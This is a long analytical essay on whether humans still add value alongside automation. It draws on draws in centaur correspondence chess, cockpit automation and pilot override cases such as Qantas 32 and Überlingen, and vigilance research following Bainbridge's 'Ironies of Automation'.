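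The third game, against Sergey Osipov in the world final, lasted 119 moves. Edwards picked an opening that would lock the pawns in place, so that he could regroup his pieces for as long as he liked. He planned to induce Black to advance the a-pawn, and then to force Black's b-pawn forward three times, from b6 to b3. With the pawn on b3, White could line up both rooks on the g-file and break through to the king. Black advanced the a-pawn almost at once, but Edwards then needed 37 moves to get the b-pawn to move one square.

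Edwards believed he could force the next step too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw. He opened the position another way, and Osipov held the draw. Edwards had a very clear human plan, but the result was the same as in the 15-move draw in the following final.

### What closed the gap

Edwards's explanation is that neural engines, notably Leela, a free program built on AlphaZero's design, and Stockfish 16, can now evaluate positions whose outcome used to be too many moves away for a computer to see. This makes sense for a position like the one before 21.Rb5. An engine with a handcrafted scoring function counts White's extra pawn after castling and has to search all the way to the blockade to find that the pawn is worthless. A trained network can learn from many similar endings that such positions are usually drawn,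 and lower the score without searching that far. Edwards also checked his own old wins with neural engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. He now thinks the main hope left for people may be to exploit small advantages by long manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, as he tried to do against Osipov.

The draw counts only partly fit this account. Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation in August 2020, but the draw share had already reached 93 per cent in final 30, which ended in 2019. Most of the rise therefore came while leading engines still used evaluations written by people. Neural engines may have eliminated the remaining wins. Final 30 had nine wins and final 31 had fifteen. Final 32 had at most four that did not involve Bock, and no game since has been won in play. Faster computers, shared opening databases and exact tables for every position with up to seven pieces all spread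 over the same years, so no single cause can be identified from the timing. In positions covered by those tables, human judgment adds nothing because the player only has to look up the result.

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, an article for *American Chess Magazine*, Edwards (2023) is more optimistic about people. He owns two servers that together examine up to about 100 million positions a second, but he insists they are still not good enough to choose the moves. When several moves have nearly equal scores, he thinks a player should not just take the top one. He advises players to choose openings that keep the pawns fixed, study every grandmaster game with that structure, and follow a plan, using the engine to test ideas rather than find them.

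Some details in the same article weaken the case. Edwards discusses games he played as Black in the final, in which he let the computer find the draw because his opponents had picked lines where it could do so easily. He attributes the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from buying fast computers, and says the sanctions also partly explain his win over Lobanov. If he is right, differences in hardware account for some of what looks like skill in these events.

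Edwards also has an explanation for the draws that proponents of the falling-to-nothing view would have trouble ruling out. He argues that draws are common because every correspondence grandmaster has learned to work with engines and puts enormous amounts of time into it. If so, the people on both sides are still contributing, and their contributions cancel out.

### What draws can hide

The cancelling is easy to write down. Suppose two players use the same engine, with strength A in Elo points, and that the first adds h₁ points to it and the second h₂. The expected result depends on the difference between the two sides:

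(A + h₁) − (A + h₂) = h₁ − h₂

When two players use the same engine, their results don't depend on the engine's strength or on whatever the two people have in common. Two finalists who each add 50 rating points should produce the same results as two who add nothing. A tournament in which everyone has an engine can therefore measure only the differences between people, not how much they add to an engine.

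Such differences still appear where the field is more mixed. In the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, one participant pointed out that the qualifying stages of the world championship still have wins, with the same engines but weaker people. An ICCF table of a seven-player preliminary group from 2025 shows that a player rated 1387 lost all six games, which accounts for six of the group's eight wins. The other six players, rated from 1846 to 2385, drew 13 of their 15 games with one another. The one rated 1846 scored 2 points in five games against much stronger opponents, where the Elo formula predicts about a third of a point. With engines available, a gap of several hundred rating points made little difference among these six. The losses of the player rated 1387 could be due to a slow computer or a lack of interest as easily as to a lack of skill.

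Draws also hide differences that really exist. Suppose that one side is better than the other, so much so that it wins every game that anybody wins, but that 98 per cent of games are draws. Its average score is

0.98 × ½ + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51

The Elo formula, solved for the rating difference, turns this into

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 7 points

A side that wins two games in every hundred and draws the rest would still draw every game of a 16-game championship final about 72 per cent of the time. To be reasonably sure that this side was better, an observer might want to see six wins and no losses, because equal sides would split six decisive games that unevenly, in one direction or the other, only about one time in 32. Six wins would take 300 games on average, or nearly nineteen finals for a single player.

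Frequent draws also make it hard for developers to compare engines playing without human help. According to another participant in the Lichess thread, the Stockfish team stopped testing new versions from balanced openings in June 2023 because wins had become so rare that the tests wasted computing time. The newer versions still beat the older ones, but only from openings chosen to favour one side. The participant estimated that an engine has to be more than 200 Elo points below the top to lose even occasional games to Stockfish from a balanced opening at three minutes a move. If draws can hide a 200-point difference between engines, they could also hide a human contribution of 30 or 40 points, about the lead that centaurs held over unattended engines in the 2014 freestyle event.

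Leaving out Dronov's forfeits, finals 33 and 34 had together produced about 183 draws in a row by August 2026. If one game in 60 had a winner, a run that long would have less than a one-in-twenty chance. Even at that rate, if the same side won every decisive game, its lead over the other finalists would be no more than about 6 Elo points. World-class correspondence players are now almost equally strong, as measured by results from the normal starting position.

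A defender of the view can accept all this and still have a good argument. If perfect play leads to a draw, as nearly everyone who studies the question believes, and an engine alone can already secure that draw against anyone, then nothing a person adds can change the result. Edwards's plan against Osipov may have been deeper than anything an engine would have found, but the game was still a draw. To a player who cares about results, a contribution that never changes one has no value. The argument depends on its second premise, that an engine alone could draw against the finalists. The championship does not test this, because an entrant could in principle let a program choose every move and the results table would not show it.

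### Attempts to bring back decisive games

The federation has looked for ways to separate players who draw all their games. Under one optional tie-break in the rules of ICCF (2025), players with equal points are ranked by the extra points they have earned under "prediction criteria". The rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win a majority there, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. The ICCF also runs events in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces and so makes most opening preparation useless. However, KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that games lost by running out of time seriously distorted the results of the final that ended in June.

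The trial with the most ambitious scoring began on 15 November 2025. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a tournament of 13 strong players and 78 games to test a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist who also donated the $2,000 in prize money. The system is meant to break ties in a game where, according to Nickel, around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn.

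Under Rutar's system, a win scores 5 points to 0. A draw in which one side finishes with more material scores 3 to 1, and a draw with equal material, or one agreed before move 31, scores 2 to 2. For example, a player with a rook against a knight usually cannot force checkmate, so under normal scoring each side gets half a point. Rutar would give the player with the rook three points and the other player one. He expects this to discourage White from choosing lifeless openings, because White starts with a small advantage and would give up the chance to turn it into a 3 to 1 draw.

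Readers of the announcement reasonably objected that extra material is an unreliable sign of who stands better, since players often sacrifice a pawn or a piece for an attack. If a player who is behind in material at the end gets fewer points for a draw, players may stop making sacrifices, and the share of draws could go up. The grandmaster Karsten Müller replied that earlier tests had been promising and predicted fewer 2–2 results than in ordinary top-level correspondence chess.

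Nobody appears to have published results from the trial yet. Correspondence games are slow, and final 33 took almost three years. The results should show whether the system can rank players who would otherwise tie. They will be weaker evidence of what people add to engines, because all 13 players can use one. If some players do much better than the rest, it may be because they steer the engine toward 3–1 draws. Current engines are designed to win or to avoid losing, not to end a drawn game a pawn ahead. Developers could remove that human advantage by training an engine on the new scoring.

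Another experiment requires participants to start from lopsided positions, like those used in engine championships, that give the side with the advantage a real chance to win. In a forum discussion started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, one of the players, Harvey Williamson, looked forward to an event where 99 per cent of the games would not be draws. With these openings, differences in strength are much less likely to be hidden by draws, but each game is still between two people using engines.

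### A match that would settle the question

Measuring what the person adds would require a match between a person with an engine and the same engine alone. Edwards comes close to proposing one. He dismisses people who think they could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and dares them to prove it. But a match between a laptop and his two servers would not separate the person's contribution from the hardware's. A fair version would give both sides the same engine, computers and number of days per move. A finalist would make every decision for one side, and a program fixed before the match would choose every move for the other, with nobody allowed to change its settings or restart a search.

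Half of the games should start from the normal position. If the engine alone drew all of those, the finalists would be adding nothing to results in correspondence chess as it is actually played. The other half should start from openings that favor one side, each played twice so that each player gets the advantage once. A finalist who won more of these pairs than the engine would be contributing something that doesn't show up in ordinary draws. Nineteen finalists playing 16 games each would produce 304 games, only slightly more than two championship finals do.

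The match would be more informative with a second program that automatically did what Edwards did by hand against Lobanov, playing out rejected moves and searching again from the resulting positions. If finalists beat the plain engine but not this one, the useful part of their work would be a procedure that software can copy. If they beat both, Edwards would be right that planning is still a human task. The 2014 freestyle event is the closest to such a match so far, but it does not settle the question because the hardware was unequal and some players were missing.

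### The "centaur phase" in software

People outside chess have already drawn the conclusion that such a match would test. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase", in which the two do better together than either does alone. He thought this phase might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. His precedent was chess, where 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking an AI's moves could beat a person or a machine working alone, but where the pair no longer has an advantage over the machine.

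His dates, which imply a period from 2006 to 2011, are about right, since human-led teams won several freestyle tournaments against unattended engines in those years. The second half of the comparison goes further than the evidence. By 2017 centaurs and engines were scoring about equally in freestyle chess, and correspondence players now almost always draw with one another. Both results are what one would expect if people had stopped adding anything, but neither shows engines alone beating centaurs by a clear margin.

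Chess also gives little support to the claim that the period in which human-machine teams outperform machines alone will be brief. Engines had overtaken unaided players by 2006 at the latest, and human-engine teams still had a small lead over unattended engines in 2014, so the period lasted at least eight years after the engine became the stronger partner. An argument that it will be much shorter in software would have to rest on how fast AI is improving at programming.

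The draws have no obvious counterpart in software. A chess player who already holds the draw gains nothing from a better move, but a program that works can still become faster, safer or cheaper to maintain. A person's contributions and mistakes could therefore still affect the result in software after they had stopped doing so in chess.

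## The view that people move to monitoring and exceptions

The argument that people end up adding nothing depends on the task staying the same while the machine improves. That is true of chess, whose rules do not change, but an airliner can run into situations its designers never thought of. Regulators and pilots' organisations therefore expect people to stay in the cockpit after automation has taken over the routine flying, so that they can monitor it and deal with whatever it cannot handle.

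The theory behind this arrangement, supervisory control, came from research in the 1960s by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at MIT on how a person on Earth might operate a machine on the Moon. Radio signals take more than two seconds to go there and back, which makes steering by hand slow and clumsy. It works better to send the machine a goal and let a computer there work out the movements. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result.

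A joint working group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots applied much the same idea to airliners. Its report, PARC/CAST (2013), recommended that every airline's policy make pilots responsible for the flight path at all times, whatever equipment is steering. The group also concluded that automation had increased what pilots need to know, because they have to manage the new systems and keep the old skills. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further. It accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but denies that automation can make up for the absence of one pilot.

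### A normal flight

On a two-hour flight, the crew first decides whether to go. A dispatcher proposes a route and a fuel load, and the captain can ask for more fuel if the forecast shows storms near the destination. One pilot enters the route into the flight management system, and the other checks the entries against the paperwork.

During the take-off run, one pilot steers while the other watches the instruments and calls out the speeds. The captain can abandon the take-off up to a speed called V1. Above that speed, the aircraft might not stop before the end of the runway, so the crew continues even if an engine fails. Software calculates V1 before departure, but the captain has to decide within a second or two whether a warning is serious enough to stop for. Soon after take-off, the crew engages the autopilot.

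The automation then flies the programmed route and adjusts the thrust. The crew compares the remaining fuel with the plan, looks for storms on the weather radar, and chooses which side to pass them on. Most airliners will not begin the descent at the point the computer calculated unless the crew first selects a lower altitude.

Near the destination, the controller may change the runway, and the crew must then reprogram the approach or steer with the simpler autopilot modes. At about 1,000 feet above the ground, the pilots check speed, descent rate, flaps and landing gear. If any of these is wrong, airline rules require them to break off the approach. They must also break it off if they cannot see the runway or its lights at a set minimum height. In ordinary weather, a pilot usually disconnects the autopilot during the last few minutes and lands by hand.

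PARC/CAST had data from cockpit observers on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world, and crews completed only one in ten as they had first programmed it. The observers noted that crews regularly switched to more basic autopilot modes because the flight management system could not easily do what a controller had asked. One airline said that one type of system could not handle an instruction to reach a certain altitude by a certain point en route. Pilots could enter the instruction in the usual way and it would look right on the display, but the system's guidance would be wrong.

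In all these cases, the pilots choose when to take over. An autopilot can also disconnect by itself, with a warning sound, when its sensors give conflicting readings or the aircraft exceeds the autopilot's limits. The crew then has to fly an aircraft that is already in trouble, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

### What crews catch

The observers recorded an equipment malfunction on about 1,800 of the ordinary flights, or 20 per cent, and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Crews dealt with both as part of the job. This is good evidence that exceptions are common, but weaker evidence that the crews prevented accidents, because many of the malfunctions were presumably too minor to endanger anyone.

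PARC/CAST also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which are serious events that stop short of an accident. Malfunctions played a part in about four of the accidents (15 per cent) and at least eleven of the incidents (more than half). The group regarded those incidents as successes for the pilots. The categories partly guarantee that result, since investigators would normally have classed an event as an accident if the crew had failed. The group also selected events that involved managing the flight path, so the percentages do not apply to accidents in general.

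In one of the incidents, people clearly caught a machine's mistake. In August 2005, a software fault in a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let the flight computers use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft pitched up and lost speed until the stall warning sounded. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, lowered the nose and returned to Perth, although the manuals had no specific instructions for the situation.

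Some of the people the group interviewed feared that failures not covered by any checklist were becoming more common. The systems in a modern cockpit are so closely connected that manufacturers cannot test every combination of faults. If those people are right, automation creates some of the exceptions that pilots are there to handle. The work left to pilots may then not shrink as the machine improves, although in chess the work left to humans does.

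Accident records are a poor guide to how much this work is worth. Suppose that in ten million flights, crews save 20 aircraft that the automation alone would have lost, and crash two that it would have landed safely. Investigators would blame the pilots for both accidents, and most of the rescues would leave no public record. Without crews, the same flights would have had 20 crashes instead of two. As with overrides in chess, the rescues have to be weighed against the mistakes, but in aviation people count the mistakes far more carefully. PARC/CAST found very few sources of data on what pilots do right, so nobody knows the real numbers.

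### Qantas 32

One of the best-documented rescues began on 4 November 2010, when an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board left Singapore for Sydney. Its No. 2 engine burst as it climbed through 7,000 feet, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) traces the failure to a badly machined oil pipe, which cracked and leaked, causing a fire that broke up a turbine disc. Pieces of the disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring.

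The captain, Richard de Crespigny, used the autopilot to level off and hold the heading. The automatic thrust control had stopped working, so he set the thrust by hand. The crew shut down the damaged engine and discharged its fire extinguishers, but got no confirmation that the extinguishers had worked.

The pilots then considered returning at once, climbing, or circling near Singapore. They chose to circle because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, and because they did not yet know what else was broken. A large number of failure messages had appeared on the screens, many with a checklist attached, and the pilots took about 50 minutes to work through them. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing.

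Some of the messages called for moving fuel between tanks. The pilots decided against it because they could not be sure that the pipes and pumps were intact. This was the clearest override of the flight. The checklists included a procedure for correcting an unbalanced fuel load, but it did not allow for a hole in a tank.

The crew next had to work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. It was about 50 tonnes over its maximum landing weight, and some of its brakes and wing surfaces were not working properly. When the crew entered the failures into the landing software, it returned no usable answer. The pilots then noticed that they had included a correction for a wet runway, although the runway was dry. When they removed it, the software gave a landing distance that left about 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled before starting the approach. After landing,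 the aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down the No. 1 engine because of the damaged wiring. Passengers evacuating down the slides would have come out beside the fuel and the running engine. The crew kept them on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, then sent them down stairs on the other side. Nobody was hurt, and the ATSB commended the crew.

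These decisions required people to combine information that no single system had, including the view from a cabin window. But the cockpit had five pilots instead of two, because one captain was being assessed and another was supervising the assessment, so the flight is weaker evidence of what a normal crew would have managed. The pilots also relied on the autopilot, the failure messages and the landing software for nearly everything they did.

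The same was true of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. US investigators concluded that the captain's decision to ditch gave the people on board the best chance of surviving. They also credited the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling. Both flights are strong evidence that people and automation can achieve more together than that automation could have alone, since neither aircraft had a system able to make the crew's main decisions.

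### Who has the last word

The Qantas crew had an hour and three quarters to decide what to believe, but crews have only seconds when two airliners are about to collide. Airliners therefore carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If a collision is likely, the two units coordinate by radio which aircraft should climb and which should descend, and each gives its crew an instruction called a resolution advisory.

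On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich saw the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the recorders showed that the crew began to descend within seven seconds and then received an advisory to climb. When one pilot pointed this out, another replied that the controller was guiding them down.

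The controller could not see the advisories on his screen. Seven seconds after the first one, he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev's crew to descend, which may have confirmed them in their decision. The 757's pilots had immediately followed their own advisory to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's system called for a steeper climb. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigators, the BFU.

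The Tupolev's pilots had to choose between the controller's instruction and TCAS's, with no clear rule to follow. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, thinks it unfair to blame them. US regulations required pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted, but he found that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not cover this. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised the ICAO rules as ambiguous. The danger was already known, because two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board had nearly collided in much the same way in January 2001.

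TCAS can work only if both crews obey it. A pilot who overrides an advisory may steer into the path of the other aircraft, whose crew is still following the plan coordinated by the two TCAS units. According to the BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, the system allows "only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it. To improve on the advisory, a pilot would need information the equipment lacked and would have to know what the other crew was about to do.

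ICAO later made explicit that pilots must follow an advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Controllers who learn that a crew is responding to an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

Collision avoidance counts against the view that people should handle the exceptions. A threatened collision is as serious an exception as any in flying, yet regulators gave the decision to the machine. The pilot flies the manoeuvre with very little discretion, and some autopilots can now fly it instead. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that any airliner with a single pilot awake during the cruise would have this function, so the pilot would only monitor it.

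### Machines that handle emergencies

Automation in fighter aircraft can take control without the pilot's approval. F-16 pilots have most often died by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented, concentrating too hard on a target, or losing consciousness in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

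The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, because a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, but does not need to activate it.

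In one case, a student pilot blacked out, and the aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet while the instructor shouted at the student to pull up. Fighter Sweep reports that the automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. It also reports that less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery, which is shorter than many blackouts.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Either figure is stronger evidence about the machine alone than Qantas 32 is about the crew alone, because an unconscious pilot contributes nothing to the recovery. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions.

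Auto GCAS deals with many causes but only has to pull up. Landing an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated takes many more steps. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, performs them in small aircraft. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), any occupant can start the system with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts. It chooses an airport using terrain and weather data, flies the approach, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

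Garmin's Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed safely, broadcasting a recorded message over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. But both pilots were conscious, the operator said in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

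The pilots had decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not take back only some of the controls, so they watched the system and stayed ready to take over completely. The landing showed that a machine can manage a whole emergency, but in this case two people had judged that it should. A pilot who had passed out could not have made that judgment, and the aircraft would presumably still have landed.

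By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only this one activation outside testing. One success is too few to estimate the failure rate. The system does not need to be nearly perfect in these aircraft, because many fly with a single pilot, often the owner, and if that pilot collapses, the only alternative is a passenger who cannot fly. It would need to be more reliable in an airliner, where a second trained pilot could take over.

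### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European rules require at least two pilots in every passenger jet, and long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be on duty. The change could reduce the number of pilots needed on those flights. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether it would be as safe as current practice.

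Under the proposal, the pilot who is awake handles exceptions for the autopilot, and the sleeping pilot handles exceptions for the pilot who is awake. An engine failure, a fire or an unexpected deviation from course would end the rest period, as would a problem that required substantial decisions or too much work for one person. Rutten and colleagues could not specify exactly when the lone pilot should call for help, because it depends on the flight and on the pilot's condition. When a passenger fell ill in a simulation, pilots who called their colleague early had less work than those who waited.

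A pilot who is asleep may be slow to help. According to Rutten and colleagues, people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would need to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

The pilot in the next seat also monitors a colleague's health. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might come too late or miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. In one of the project's experiments, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue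 during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was discovered only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the options together. The researchers thought software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Toilet breaks were another difficulty, because the experiments used single-pilot periods of 150 minutes and healthy pilots need the toilet slightly more often than that.

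Some results favoured the proposal. Lone pilots rated their normal workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. However, the fire began only after the second pilot was awake and back in the cockpit, so the test left out the most dangerous minutes. It also involved few crews.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding the proposal unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The experiments do not support a prediction about all future equipment, and pilots have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell.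 Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also lengthened the hours that pilots may be on duty.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, a Mexico Business News report on the agency's January 2025 plan. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said after the study that the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. In late 2026, airliners still fly with two pilots at the controls.

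EASA is preparing requirements for "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor the crew's alertness, for aircraft that keep both pilots. Airlines could then compare how quickly the equipment and the other pilot detect that a pilot is unwell, without relying on the equipment alone.

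## The view that the remaining human role is unreliable

Long before anyone proposed equipment to check whether pilots are alert, psychologists doubted that people could watch a machine for hours without losing attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people a backup role while removing much of what they need to perform it. Her five-page paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

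### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think of the operator as slow and unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could automate, whether or not people are good at them. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it is not working correctly.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting by hand, the process moves smoothly to the new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. That person will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet people take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires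 more skill than usual.

The operator also has to understand how the process behaves, and people acquire and keep that understanding by running it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. Even an experienced operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act with much less information.

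Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. A person may be unable to check a computer's decisions because it makes them faster and uses more information. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, Bainbridge argued, an operator who has to judge which of its decisions to accept has been given "an impossible task".

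This last point is too strong for much of flying. A pilot can see that the aircraft has drifted 500 feet from its assigned altitude without repeating the autopilot's calculations. The point applies better to a calculated landing distance or a fuel prediction, where a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at taking over. She did not conclude that designers should remove the operator.

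### How well people watch

Research on how well people keep watch began with the problem of detecting submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War missed more signals from German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

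In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second, and had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Some watched for an hour or two, and others had a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed lower for the rest of the watch, but the break restored it completely.

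Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and it was smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an initial decline of about 10 per cent, then a more gradual one over two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which observers detected roughly 65 to 85 per cent of signals at first and still detected more than half at the end. People can therefore keep watching after half an hour, but someone who misses a quarter or half of the signals is a poor final safeguard against a dangerous failure.

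Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. An observer may become worse at distinguishing a signal from the background, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures the ability to distinguish signals as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an observer first reports 84 per cent of the skips and wrongly reports a skip on 16 per cent of the ordinary steps. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the two rates are 69 and 7 per cent, which gives about 0.5 − (−1.5), again 2. The observer now misses almost twice as many skips but can still distinguish them just as well.

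*Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes the decline in many experiments to this kind of caution, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. If that is right, greater reliability makes even a diligent monitor's job harder. A pilot who has seen hundreds of odd readings turn out to be harmless has good reason to expect the same of the next one. According to the 2025 review, the decline may also occur because observers look away or start thinking about something else.

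A cockpit is busier than Mackworth's clock, which may help pilots stay alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which observers monitored 6 to 36 sources of signals. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout.

Other tasks can also draw attention away from the automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation during four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

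After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine caught about a third of its misses, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very well, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore visible, and people missed them because they were attending to steering and fuel. Dividing attention this way is sensible most of the time, but it leaves the automation unchecked when the person is busiest.

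An airline pilot might go years without seeing the kind of failure that participants in these experiments saw several times an hour. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and understanding to decline without practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested the two separately and found that she was mostly right about understanding.

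Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines for about five hours, mostly in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. The colleague in the other seat worked for the researchers and carried out routine requests, but would not point out problems or suggest solutions.

To test hand control, the researchers switched off the autopilot, and then also the flight director, which tells a pilot where to steer. On arrivals without either aid, pilots strayed from the course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven. With the autopilot on, they missed four of 48 speeds. The climb away from an abandoned approach was harder. Without the flight director, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with two when they had it. Their hand-flying was rusty in places, but they could still fly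 the aircraft, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids off.

The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, all but one could tune the first beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

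The researchers also introduced three instrument failures after disabling the system that would have announced them. The numbers below are pilots out of 16.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned altitude | 13 |
| Wrong heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
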